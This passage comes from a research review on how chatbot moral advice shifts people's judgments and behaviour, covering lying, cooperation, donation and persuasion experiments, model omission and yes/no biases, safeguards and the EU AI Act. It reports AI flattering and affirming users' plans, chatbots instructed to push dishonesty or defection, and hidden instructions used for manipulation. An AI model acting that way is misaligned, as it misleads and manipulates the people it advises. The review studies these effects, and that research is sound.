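It may also matter whether participants had to give a first answer. In the ChatGPT trolley experiment, participants saw the advice before judging, so some had no settled view to defend and others already agreed with it. Wolff's participants had all given a first answer, and the advice in the cases above opposed every one of them. However, people in the conspiracy experiment had also stated their belief beforehand, so people can still change their minds after recording an answer. Researchers could isolate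 the effect of a first answer by asking a random half of participants for one and then giving everyone the same advice.

Another explanation is that people argue less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a study in which Geoff Tomaino and a co-author had participants talk to an AI that tried to change their minds, but told some of them that it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They saw less point in arguing because they thought an AI could not be persuaded. People who argue come up with reasons for their own position, which strengthens it.

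The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer. This could be one reason the AI label made so little difference in studies of moral advice that used written recommendations.

If Tomaino's explanation is right, sycophancy could weaken a chatbot's influence when it does disagree. Someone who objects to its view of the wedding and sees it quickly back down learns that arguing with it works. The next time it criticises them, they may argue more and, by doing so, convince themselves further of their original position.

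## From changed judgments to changed behaviour

In most experiments on AI moral advice, participants only move a slider or pick an option in an imaginary dilemma. When the dilemma is whether to keep a promise or sell a laptop online for an extra $100, for example, they neither gain nor lose the money, whatever they recommend. If people follow advice partly because doing so has no consequences for them, these experiments overstate how much advice would change their behaviour.

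Real stakes could also make advice more influential. Someone tempted to keep money they ought to share may welcome an advisor who approves of keeping it. The effect of real money probably depends on whether the advice favours the person's interests, so researchers need to test both advice that does and advice that doesn't.

### Lying for money

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 participants each roll a die in private and report the number. Each point reported was worth £0.50, up to £3 for a 6, and one participant in ten was paid. The researchers could not tell whether an individual had lied, but they could detect lying in a group because honest reports average 3.5.

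The researchers asked 367 other people to write short pieces of advice. Some could earn a bonus if a reader then reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a 6. The researchers trained GPT-J, an early open language model, on these texts to produce similar advice. Participants read one text or none before reporting. Some readers knew whether a person or an AI had written it, while others knew only that the two were equally likely. The table shows the results for those who did not know the source.

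| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| Honest, from the AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19% |
| Dishonest, from the AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 39% |

Dishonest advice increased lying, but honest advice made no detectable difference. The AI and human advisors had similar effects (the gap between 32% and 39% could be due to chance). Telling participants that an AI had written the dishonest advice did not stop the advice from increasing lying, since their average report was 4.61.

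These figures allow a rough comparison with imaginary dilemmas. If people who ignored the dishonest AI advice reported a 6 as often as people who received no advice, then about 15% adopted the advice, close to the one in seven who seem to adopt brief advice in Wolff's experiments. The extra sixes explain only about half of the rise in the average report. The rest presumably came from smaller lies, such as rolling a 2 and reporting a 5.

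This advice therefore had more than a weak influence even when real money was at stake, although the amounts were small. Participants had a one-in-ten chance of being paid, so reporting a number one higher was worth 5p on average.

#### Why honest advice did so little

Advice to be honest could have reduced lying, since people without advice exaggerated their die rolls by about half a point. But people who lie about a die roll already know they are supposed to be honest, whereas advice to lie may give them a justification they had not thought of.

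Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Among those who knew the source, people who had read dishonest advice considered over-reporting more justifiable than people who had read honest advice did (41 compared with 28 out of 100), and they also thought it was more common. When Leib and colleagues took such ratings into account, the gap between the reports that followed dishonest and honest AI advice shrank from 0.59 to 0.40. However, participants gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been excusing a lie they had already told.

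Honest AI advice may still have some effect. Allowing for the margin of error, it could have reduced the average report by as much as 0.28, more than half of the exaggeration. But the direction of the asymmetry matches some results from imaginary dilemmas. In Wolff's second experiment and the AdviceAI study by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice from an AI also moved people further than altruistic advice did.

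### Sharing the blame

Advice can also help people feel less responsible for what they do, which is one of the known reasons for taking it. In the die experiment, participants divided responsibility for their report between themselves and the advisor, from 0 (all theirs) to 100 (all the advisor's). The average was 28 when they knew the advisor was an AI and 27 when they knew it was a person, so they assigned about as much responsibility to an AI as to a person. But participants who assigned more responsibility to the advisor did not report higher numbers, which is evidence that shifting responsibility was not the main reason dishonest advice worked.

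Other people may not accept advice as an excuse for selfish behaviour. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested this by letting people pay to punish someone who had followed or ignored advice. Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read selfish or prosocial advice from GPT-4 or a person.

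A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishment. Each point spent took away three of the decision-maker's points. Evaluators knew who had given the advice and what it recommended, but did not read it. The table shows how much they spent punishing the selfish choice.

| What the selfish person had been told | Advice from AI | Advice from a person |
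|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| To be prosocial | 6.03 | 6.21 |
| Nothing | 5.41 | 5.41 |

Following selfish advice reduced the average penalty by about a fifth, from about 65p to 52p, and ignoring prosocial advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the advisor was an AI made no detectable difference. The selfish choice had earned an extra £1.60, so it was still profitable after the penalty, with or without selfish advice.

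Evaluators did assign slightly less responsibility to the AI than to a human advisor when someone followed selfish advice (36 compared with 38 out of 100). This agrees with Myers and Everett's participants, who said they would place more blame on someone who followed an AI. A two-point gap may be too small to affect how much people will pay to punish. The two questions also differed, because evaluators divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the advisor but could punish only the decision-maker.

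These results suggest that moral advice is a useful excuse only when it recommends what the person already wanted to do. Someone who asks an honest advisor and then ignores the answer may look worse than if they had never asked. That would give people with selfish plans a social reason to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. But the decision-makers in this experiment had not sought approval, and evaluators might be less lenient towards someone who rephrased a question until a chatbot gave the answer they wanted.

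### Cooperation games

Advice to behave well has had more success in economic games. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that advice from both people and generative AI made players more prosocial, with human advice having the larger effect. Babin and Chauhan's 2024 appendix gives the rules of the three games:

- **Stag hunt.** Two players each choose without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 100 tokens. A player who doesn't cooperate gets 50 whatever happens, and one who cooperates alone gets nothing.
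- **Public goods game.** Two players each have 100 tokens and decide how many to put in a shared fund. The fund grows by 50%, and they split it equally.
- **Dictator game.** One player divides 100 tokens with another, who has to accept.

Babin and Chauhan report that human advice raised the probability of cooperating in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions in the public goods game by 19%, and contributions in the dictator game by 8%. The stakes were about a dollar, since a token was worth one US cent and participants were paid for only one of the three games.

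The effect was smallest in the dictator game, the only game where being generous could not also earn the player more. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns more on average when the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. Advice to cooperate may therefore change what players expect others to do without making the players themselves kinder.

Human advice may have had more influence on players because of its content, not because it came from a person. In Babin and Chauhan's study, people's advice was more specific and referred more to social norms, whereas the AI's advice focused on reasoning, risk and strategy. This difference could explain why the result seems to conflict with the label experiments, which used the same words for both sources and found that the source made little difference.

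In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) used live conversations. Their 500 US participants played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Each player earned five points if both cooperated and two if both defected. If only one defected, that player got seven and the other got one. Each point was worth 10p.

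Four-fifths of the participants could first chat for four minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to promote either cooperation or defection. Among players who did not know about these instructions, the chatbot that promoted defection reduced cooperation, but the one that promoted cooperation had no clear effect on choices. This is the same asymmetry as in the die experiment. The chatbot also influenced players who knew which option it favoured.

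### The £97 donation

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which way the advice would lean, rewarded advisors for pushing in one direction, or had advisors write about a game they had just played. A chatbot that someone asks for help with a decision usually has no such instructions. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues is closer to that situation. They told ChatGPT-5.5 only that a user would ask about splitting a possible £97 prize with a malaria charity, and that it should stay on that topic.

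The final sample of 572 people included those who served as human advisors. Participants who received advice first stated a non-binding preference, then chatted and made their real decision. On average, people gave £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The experiment's results are consistent with anything from a rise of about £1 in the average gift to a fall of £10, compared with no advice. So the AI is unlikely to have made people much more generous, though it may have reduced giving moderately.

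Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advisors' (5.0 compared with 3.5, d = 0.91) and of higher quality, and said it had changed their minds slightly more. But these opinions did not carry over to how much they gave. The amount they first had in mind was by far the best predictor of their final gift, accounting for about two-thirds of the variation by a rough calculation from the published test statistics.

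#### Why the better-rated advisor had no more effect

Maier and colleagues attribute this result to the AI moving towards its users by accommodating what they said. When asked directly how to split the prize, the model gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, both as a participant and as an advisor. In live chats where it suggested a sum, the average was only £36.7, almost identical to the £35.9 that human advisors suggested. The human advisors already resembled the people they advised because they came from the same population.

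The transcripts support this. The AI explicitly or implicitly affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. It never openly challenged a plan, and human advisors did so in only 3% of conversations.

Advice that is close to what someone already thinks can hardly change their view, even if they give it a lot of weight, as in the example of the missed wedding.

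However, accommodation does not explain everything. Human advisors affirmed users about half as often as the AI did, but they had no more influence on donations. The AI's average suggestion was also about £11 above the average gift, so either the people who received a suggestion had planned to give more than others, or they gave less than the AI recommended. In many chats, the AI suggested no sum.

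Previous research on agreement suggests that affirmation should at least make people surer of their decision. Participants' average confidence was 82.7 after AI advice and 78.7 without advice, but this difference could be due to chance. Those who talked to a person were just as confident (83.4), even though human advisors affirmed them much less often.

### An AI with a goal

An AI can change what people do with their money by talking to them, when it tries to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI competed with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by about 21p, almost 15p more than the canvassers did.

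The amounts at stake probably do not explain why this AI succeeded and the one in the £97 experiment did not. If the roughly 420 people who made a decision were competing for a single £97 prize, each person's expected winnings were about 23p, less than the £1 bonus. People may still feel differently about a large prize they probably won't win than about a pound they already have. The more likely explanation is that only this AI had the goal of raising donations, but no experiment has changed the AI's goal while keeping everything else the same.

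AI can also influence behaviour that doesn't involve money. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to a persuasive AI about a real petition supported it more and were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it. But the size of the AI's effect on support did not predict the size of its effect on signing. People who learned more from the conversation changed their attitudes more but were no more likely to sign.

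This makes it hard to predict behaviour from ratings. An argument may convince people that a cause is good without getting them to act, and a direct request may get a signature from someone whose opinion has hardly changed. Similarly, a user could agree with a chatbot that they owe their brother an apology but never call him.

### How long the change lasts

Most experiments measure people's judgments immediately after the advice. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured them again two weeks later. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot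 argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

| Ratings of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Non-moral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes lasted, but the paper's claim that they grew stronger goes too far, since the ratings just after the chat and two weeks later did not differ reliably. The published effect sizes, about 0.7 to 2.3, also make the changes sound bigger than they were, because they compare a change with how much people's ratings vary, and these ratings varied little. After two weeks, the lenient chatbot had moved people by two-thirds of a point, and they still considered the acts clearly immoral.

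Regression to the mean could also explain the change. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to drift anyway. The comparison scenarios do not remove this problem on their own, because their average rating was near the middle, where upward and downward drifts largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A larger study could check by comparing the discussed acts with other acts that the same people had initially rated just as high or low.

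Participants also said how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, which is a step closer to action. The chatbot's influence on these answers was weak and inconsistent. They shifted slightly overall immediately after the conversations, but that shift had disappeared two weeks later. However, people whom the chatbot had urged to be stricter did favour more punishment by then.

#### Advice in the opposite direction

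A judgment that lasts two weeks unchallenged may still change quickly when someone argues the other side. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 30 of the military cadets followed advice to minimise total deaths. Nearly all of them changed their answer again when the same advisor recommended protecting civilians, and 16 returned to their original answer.

About a third of all the cadets finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their original answer did, and only one cadet finished with an answer that protected them less. The second recommendation seems to have cancelled the effect of the first and often moved people a little past their original answers.

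Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, and most had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start. They may have followed the second recommendation because it came last or because it agreed with what they already thought. No group stopped after the first recommendation, so some cadets might have returned to their original answers even without opposing advice. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a changed answer as a settled moral conviction, since a person who follows a chatbot's advice may later follow a friend's opposite advice.

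#### Acting on personal advice weeks later

The largest study of what people do after talking to a chatbot is Luettgau and colleagues' trial of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

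The second figure makes the first less impressive. Many people may say they followed advice when asked, or they may really have tried the chatbot's suggestions about gardening. Either way, the three-quarters figure does not mean that a chatbot changed what three-quarters of people did, because nobody checked their reports and some would have taken the advised step anyway.

People seemed willing to follow the advice even on serious matters. Among those with the most serious problems, 62% reported following it, and the rate was similar for high-stakes and low-stakes recommendations. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate of reported compliance slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

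Discussing a personal problem temporarily reduced people's well-being, and after two to three weeks their well-being was no different from that of people who had talked about hobbies. This is weak evidence about whether the advice they received was morally good, because doing the right thing can leave someone worse off.

Regular users may also respond differently from people who have one conversation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI every day for five days. Some used an AI that remembered earlier chats, others used one that had a summary of their personal information, and the rest used one with neither. How competent and useful participants found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Because everyone used an AI, the study cannot separate the effect of repeated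 use from that of answering the same questions every day. It also did not track whether particular moral judgments lasted.

### When advice should have large effects

The evidence for a large effect is strongest when the advice pushes in one direction. Nearly all the clear changes in judgment or behaviour came from an advisor whose recommendation the researchers had chosen, or from an AI instructed to persuade. An ordinary chatbot that adapts to each user may encourage one person to give £10 and another to give £50, leaving the average gift unchanged. That could affect both people, but an experiment that compares average gifts would miss it.

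Advice should also influence people more when they do not yet know what they want to do. Most people can quickly say how much of a £97 prize they would share, but few have already decided what they would do about a runaway trolley. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who asked more questions about the ethics of the decision changed their planned gift more, which is what we would expect if they were still undecided. This is only weak evidence, because the result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

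Hypothetical experiments probably exaggerate the influence of advice that calls for a sacrifice, because it is easy to agree to give away money that does not exist. They may understate the influence of advice that lets people keep money, because real money gives people a reason to want that advice to be right. The die experiment fits this, but nobody seems to have given the same moral advice to one group with real stakes and another with imaginary ones. Until someone does, a chatbot making people more altruistic on a slider is only weak evidence that it would make them more generous with real money. A shift towards selfishness on the slider may be a better guide to what they would do.

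## Manipulation through moral advice and what limits it

In most of the experiments where advice clearly changed what people thought or did, researchers chose the advisor's recommendation in advance. An employer, a political party or the company behind a chatbot could do the same with worse motives.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to influence someone by impairing their judgment, for example by deceiving them about relevant facts or hiding the advisor's aims. Recital 29, an explanatory paragraph in the European Union's AI Act, similarly describes manipulative techniques that nudge people in a way that "subverts and impairs their autonomy, decision-making and free choices".

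A recommendation alone does not show whether it is manipulative. Suppose an employee asks a workplace chatbot whether to report a colleague who pads expense claims, and the chatbot recommends keeping quiet. If the employer had secretly instructed it to discourage reports, this would be manipulation. If the chatbot explained that the company prefers to settle these matters informally, and gave accurate reasons, it would be honest persuasion. The recommendation could also be an error, if the chatbot had misread the company's policy, or the result of an unintended bias, if it leaned towards doing nothing in all sorts of dilemmas.

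Manipulation and unintended bias need different remedies. A ban on manipulation does not address bias that nobody intended, and fact-checking will not expose a hidden aim if every statement in the reply is true.

Some cases fall between deliberate manipulation and unintended bias. A company that trains a chatbot to win users' approval may unintentionally produce one that flatters them, for example by reassuring someone about missing a brother's wedding. If the company finds out and keeps the flattery because it brings users back, it can no longer call the bias unintended.

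### Why moral advice is exposed

Someone with a biased financial adviser can eventually compare their returns with the market, but the employee who kept quiet about the expense claims has no such benchmark, so bad advice may go undetected.

People also have little idea whether advice has changed their judgment. In the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found a chatbot with a hidden aim no more or less convincing than one that kept to non-moral topics.

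Privacy removes another check on manipulation. If a manager told everyone in the office not to report misconduct, colleagues would discuss it and somebody would object. When a chatbot tells one employee the same thing, nobody else hears it, and the employee may not ask anyone for a second opinion.

Brief advice probably changes the answers of only a minority of users, so controlling a chatbot does not mean controlling its users. The greater concern is a modest influence on a very large number of people.

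### The effect on a population

The adoption share makes it possible to estimate that influence. Suppose people are choosing between two options, and let:

- r be the share of people who consult the AI about the choice;
- w be the adoption share among them;
- q be the share of the AI's advice that favours the first option;
- p be the share of people who would choose that option without advice.

People who do not consult the AI choose the first option at the rate p. Among those who do, a share w adopt the advice and so choose the option at the rate q, while the rest ignore it and choose at the rate p. Adding the groups together gives:

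share choosing the option = (1 − r)p + r[wq + (1 − w)p] = p + rw(q − p)

Subtracting p leaves the effect of the advice:

change = r × w × (q − p)

Suppose a fifth of people consult the AI, 30% of them adopt its advice, 90% of the advice favours the first option, and half of people would choose that option without it. The share choosing the first option then rises by 0.2 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. In a country where 10 million people face the choice, an extra 240,000 would choose the first option, which is enough to decide a close vote.

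These inputs are on the high side for most moral questions. An adoption share of 0.15, which fits several of Wolff's experiments better, would halve the change to 1.2 points. Few decisions would lead a fifth of the population to ask a chatbot, and if only 2% asked, the change would fall further, to 0.12 points.

The effect nearly disappears if w is close to zero, because almost nobody follows the advice. It disappears entirely if q equals p, which happens when a chatbot recommends whatever each user already favours. Such a sycophantic chatbot could talk to everyone in the country without changing the total, though it might make people surer of their choices.

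The formula assumes that people adopt advice equally readily in both directions, but in some experiments they followed selfish advice more than altruistic advice. Suppose users would split evenly if left alone and the AI recommends each option half the time, but 20% of those given selfish advice adopt it and only 10% of those given altruistic advice do. Selfish advice then raises selfish choices by 10 points among the half of users who receive it, and altruistic advice lowers them by 5 points among the other half. Balanced advice therefore raises selfish choices by 2.5 points overall.

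#### Why one model's lean does not cancel

Human advisors also lean, but not all in the same direction. If a hundred advisors with equal numbers of followers each leaned 40 points towards one option or the other at random, most of the leans would cancel, leaving an average of around 4 points (40 divided by the square root of 100). With the same r and w as before, the change would typically be about 0.24 percentage points. If everyone instead consulted a single model with a lean of 40 points, there would be no cancellation and the change would be 2.4 percentage points.

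Friends' opinions are not independent of one another, since friends share a culture and often read the same newspaper. Consulting several AI models may not add much independence either if companies train them in similar ways. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that communities that take similar AI advice on personal matters could make more uniform decisions.

A widely used model also gives a manipulator one target instead of thousands of separate advisors. But researchers can put the same dilemma to a model a thousand times and measure which way its advice leans, which they can't do with a person's friends. This only works if the model gives researchers the same advice it gives everyone else. Tests of the public version, for example, would not reveal an employer's secret instructions to its workplace chatbot.

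### Leans that nobody intended

The best-known evidence that models lean the same way comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to the same thirteen moral dilemmas and nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, a preference psychologists call omission bias, and they did so more than people did.

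Defaults also affected how altruistic the models were. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a disliked job that helps others. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

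The models also had a second bias, which people hardly showed. They tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. For example, a model might say no to leaving an important call to help a roommate, and also say no to staying on the call. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording made a difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

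Both biases probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, while the version without that training did not. If this holds for other models, companies that train their chatbots in similar ways will produce similar biases without intending to.

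A bias towards inaction favours the status quo however people word their questions. The effect of a bias towards answering "no" depends on the wording, so across a population it would cancel out if equal numbers of people asked "Should I report him?" and "Should I keep quiet?". But people probably ask mostly about the step they are thinking of taking. "No" then also means doing nothing, and the two biases reinforce each other.

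Maier told Dolan that the study did not examine how users react to biased advice. Knowing a model's lean gives a value for q but not for w.

#### Do newer models lean the same way?

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. The first question is whether the driver should have a friend put the deer down. In the second, the friend is about to do so, and the question is whether the driver should stop them. Someone who answers "no" to both prefers inaction even though it leads to opposite outcomes for the deer.

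| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Most of these models still lean towards inaction, but Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o chose action both times slightly more often than they chose inaction both times. The researchers also picked dilemmas likely to expose the bias. The average rate of choosing inaction both times was 16.6% for these dilemmas, compared with 7.5% for a random sample from the full pool.

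A more serious problem with the test is that "no" always means inaction. A model biased toward the word "no" would get the same score as one biased toward inaction, so the table cannot show which bias a model has.

That matters because at least one of these models is strongly biased towards the word "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Huang varied the order of the answers and sometimes replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 (always pulled towards "no") to +1 (always pulled towards "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without extended reasoning. Most of this bias came from the word itself and the rest from its position as the last option. Extended reasoning greatly reduced the bias.

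Some newer models lean the other way. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no overall bias towards "yes" or "no" (−0.08), but with neutral labels it tended to endorse whatever the question proposed (+0.42). Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar but weaker tendency. If one user asks such a model whether to report a colleague and another asks whether to keep quiet, the model might tell both that their plan is right.

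These results may exaggerate the problem for ordinary users, who read paragraphs rather than one-word answers. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of replies committed to one option, and the decisions agreed closely with the models' ratings of the same options on numerical scales. But Huang's prompt described both courses of action. A user who asks "Should I report him?" mentions only one, so the wording of the question could still influence the reply.

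Newer models therefore have leanings, but these vary in size and direction, and it is unclear how much of the apparent omission bias is a preference for inaction.

#### How much would such a lean matter?

The figures from Lee and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much AI advice could increase inaction. A model that is consistent about outcomes recommends inaction in one question of each pair, or half the time. On average, the five models in the table recommended it about 55.5% of the time. If people would otherwise split evenly, the models recommend inaction 5.5 percentage points more often than people would choose it. If a fifth of people consult the AI and 30% of those adopt its advice, inaction in the population would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

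Even this may be too high, because people also have an omission bias, so many of those advised to do nothing would have done nothing anyway. The 2.4-point change in the earlier example required a lean of 40 points. A model with secret instructions could easily have a lean that large on a particular question, but the unintended leans in these newer models seem to be much smaller.

### Persuasion on purpose

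Research on political persuasion shows how persuasive an AI can be when it does have such instructions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a 100-point scale. They then spent around 14 minutes in a text conversation with an AI or a person trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and earned bonuses for success.

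The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. In Wolff's fourth experiment, by comparison, 13% of people switched after an AI opposed the moral choice they had just made.

The studies differ too much for that gap to show that people are more open to persuasion about politics than about morality. Wolff's participants read a short piece of advice, while the political participants had a long exchange with an AI set up only to change their minds. The political participants were also judging public policy, not a choice they had just made themselves. Some of the 48% would have changed their answer even after a neutral chat, so that figure is not an adoption share.

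The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. This advantage might be smaller for moral advice, where supporting arguments have added little to a bare recommendation.

Persuading people with accurate information is not manipulation, even if an AI does it better than the best human persuaders. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so someone who asks only for a persuasive chatbot may get a misleading one. They tested 19 models in experiments with almost 77,000 participants and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

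### Safeguards and the evidence for them

#### Recording one's own view first

Writing down an answer before asking the chatbot may not make its advice less influential. In Wolff's experiments, the adoption share was no lower when people had already given an answer than in the first two experiments, where they had not. This is only a loose comparison, because the dilemmas differed.

A written answer also shows users whether they have changed their minds. People are bad at noticing such changes, so the record might prompt them to ask why they changed. It could also make them defend a first answer that was wrong.

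#### Seeing opposing advice

The evidence is better for hearing opposing advice. Wolff's third experiment and the study of military cadets both suggest that such advice can cancel much of a recommendation's influence.

But opposing advice shifts overall opinion when most people already agree. Suppose 90% of people think it is wrong to forge a supervisor's signature. If 15% adopt whatever they are advised and pick at random between two opposing recommendations, the share who think it is wrong falls to 84%. Wolff chose dilemmas that divided opinion fairly evenly, so the experiment could not reveal this problem.

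Telling a model to argue with itself may not make its advice more balanced. Lee and colleagues had eight models give a tentative answer, make the best case for the opposite answer, and then decide. The share of pairs in which the models chose inaction both times rose from 30% to 40%. It fell from 30% to 21% when the models first stated a general moral principle, and to 14% when they reasoned step by step. With both of these methods, the models also chose action both times more often, so part of the bias reversed instead of disappearing.

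#### Giving considerations without a verdict

A chatbot could set out what matters in a decision and leave the conclusion to the user. This would probably reduce its influence a good deal, since most of that influence seems to come from the recommendation. But no experiment in this literature seems to have tested the arguments without a recommendation.

Some users would probably still infer a verdict, since readers in Cheng and colleagues' research often took neutral replies as approval. A manipulator could also exploit the format by leaving out considerations that favour one side, and users may find this harder to notice than a one-sided recommendation.

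#### Stating uncertainty

Specific expressions of doubt seem to work better than general warnings, at least on factual questions. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that current models cannot reliably express uncertainty, and on questions of value nobody can measure how much doubt is justified.

Hedging is a reasonable safeguard against a chatbot's unintentional errors, but a much weaker one against manipulation, because whoever gives the chatbot a hidden aim can also tell it to sound certain.

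#### Ethical literacy

Krügel and colleagues have more faith in users. They argue that people follow a chatbot's moral advice because many lack a solid ethical stance of their own. They recommend teaching "ethical literacy" alongside an understanding of how chatbots work, though their experiment did not test such teaching.

Other findings give this proposal mixed support. Moral conviction about a particular issue makes people harder to sway on it, but caring about morality in general does not. Teaching people to distrust chatbots may not help much, since distrust has made little difference to whether people follow their advice.

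Being hard to persuade is different from reasoning well, because firm convictions protect mistaken views from good advice as effectively as they protect sound views from manipulation. Researchers could randomly assign people to take an ethics course, then test whether it made them better at rejecting bad advice while still accepting good advice.

#### Disclosing the advisor's interests

Requiring advisors to disclose a hidden aim can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisors who had been able to examine it more closely. Some advisors earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. When advisors who were paid for high estimates had to disclose that incentive, they recommended even higher figures. Participants discounted the advice,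 but not by enough, and made worse estimates than when the conflict of interest stayed hidden.

Only part of this is likely to apply to chatbots. Human advisors may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel they have done their duty by giving a warning. A notice on the screen will not by itself change a chatbot's advice, although the company that instructs it could respond as the human advisors did.

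Listeners who know that an advisor is biased still do not know how far to correct for it. In Aharon and colleagues' cooperation game, a chatbot influenced even players who knew which option it favoured. Teng and colleagues cite another study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

Disclosure may do more good before the conversation starts. An employee who knows that the company has told its chatbot to discourage reports can ask someone else for advice. Disclosure also gives journalists and regulators a statement they can hold the company to.

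### What the law and developers' rules cover

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans subliminal and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made (DLA Piper, 2025). Significant harm must be reasonably likely too (Paul, Weiss, *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*). These conditions are cumulative, according to the German federal regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, *Prohibited practices*), so a practice that fails one of them falls outside the ban.

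Legal commentators disagree about whether the ban requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidance as requiring that the company supplying or using the system intend to cause significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even without an intention to manipulate. The phrase "or the effect" in the Article seems to favour the second reading, at least for the distortion of behaviour. If so, the ban could cover some unintended biases.

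The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most moral advice. *Recital 29* refers in particular to harm to physical and psychological health and to financial interests. If a chatbot talks an employee out of reporting some padded expense claims, the employee may suffer no such harm. Most of the 240,000 people in the earlier example wouldn't either, even if their combined choices decided a vote. The ban is better suited to a chatbot that leads one vulnerable person into serious harm than to one that slightly influences millions of ordinary decisions.

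The Commission's guidelines also allow "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World describes as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. If an employer's chatbot openly argued for handling complaints informally, that would probably qualify.

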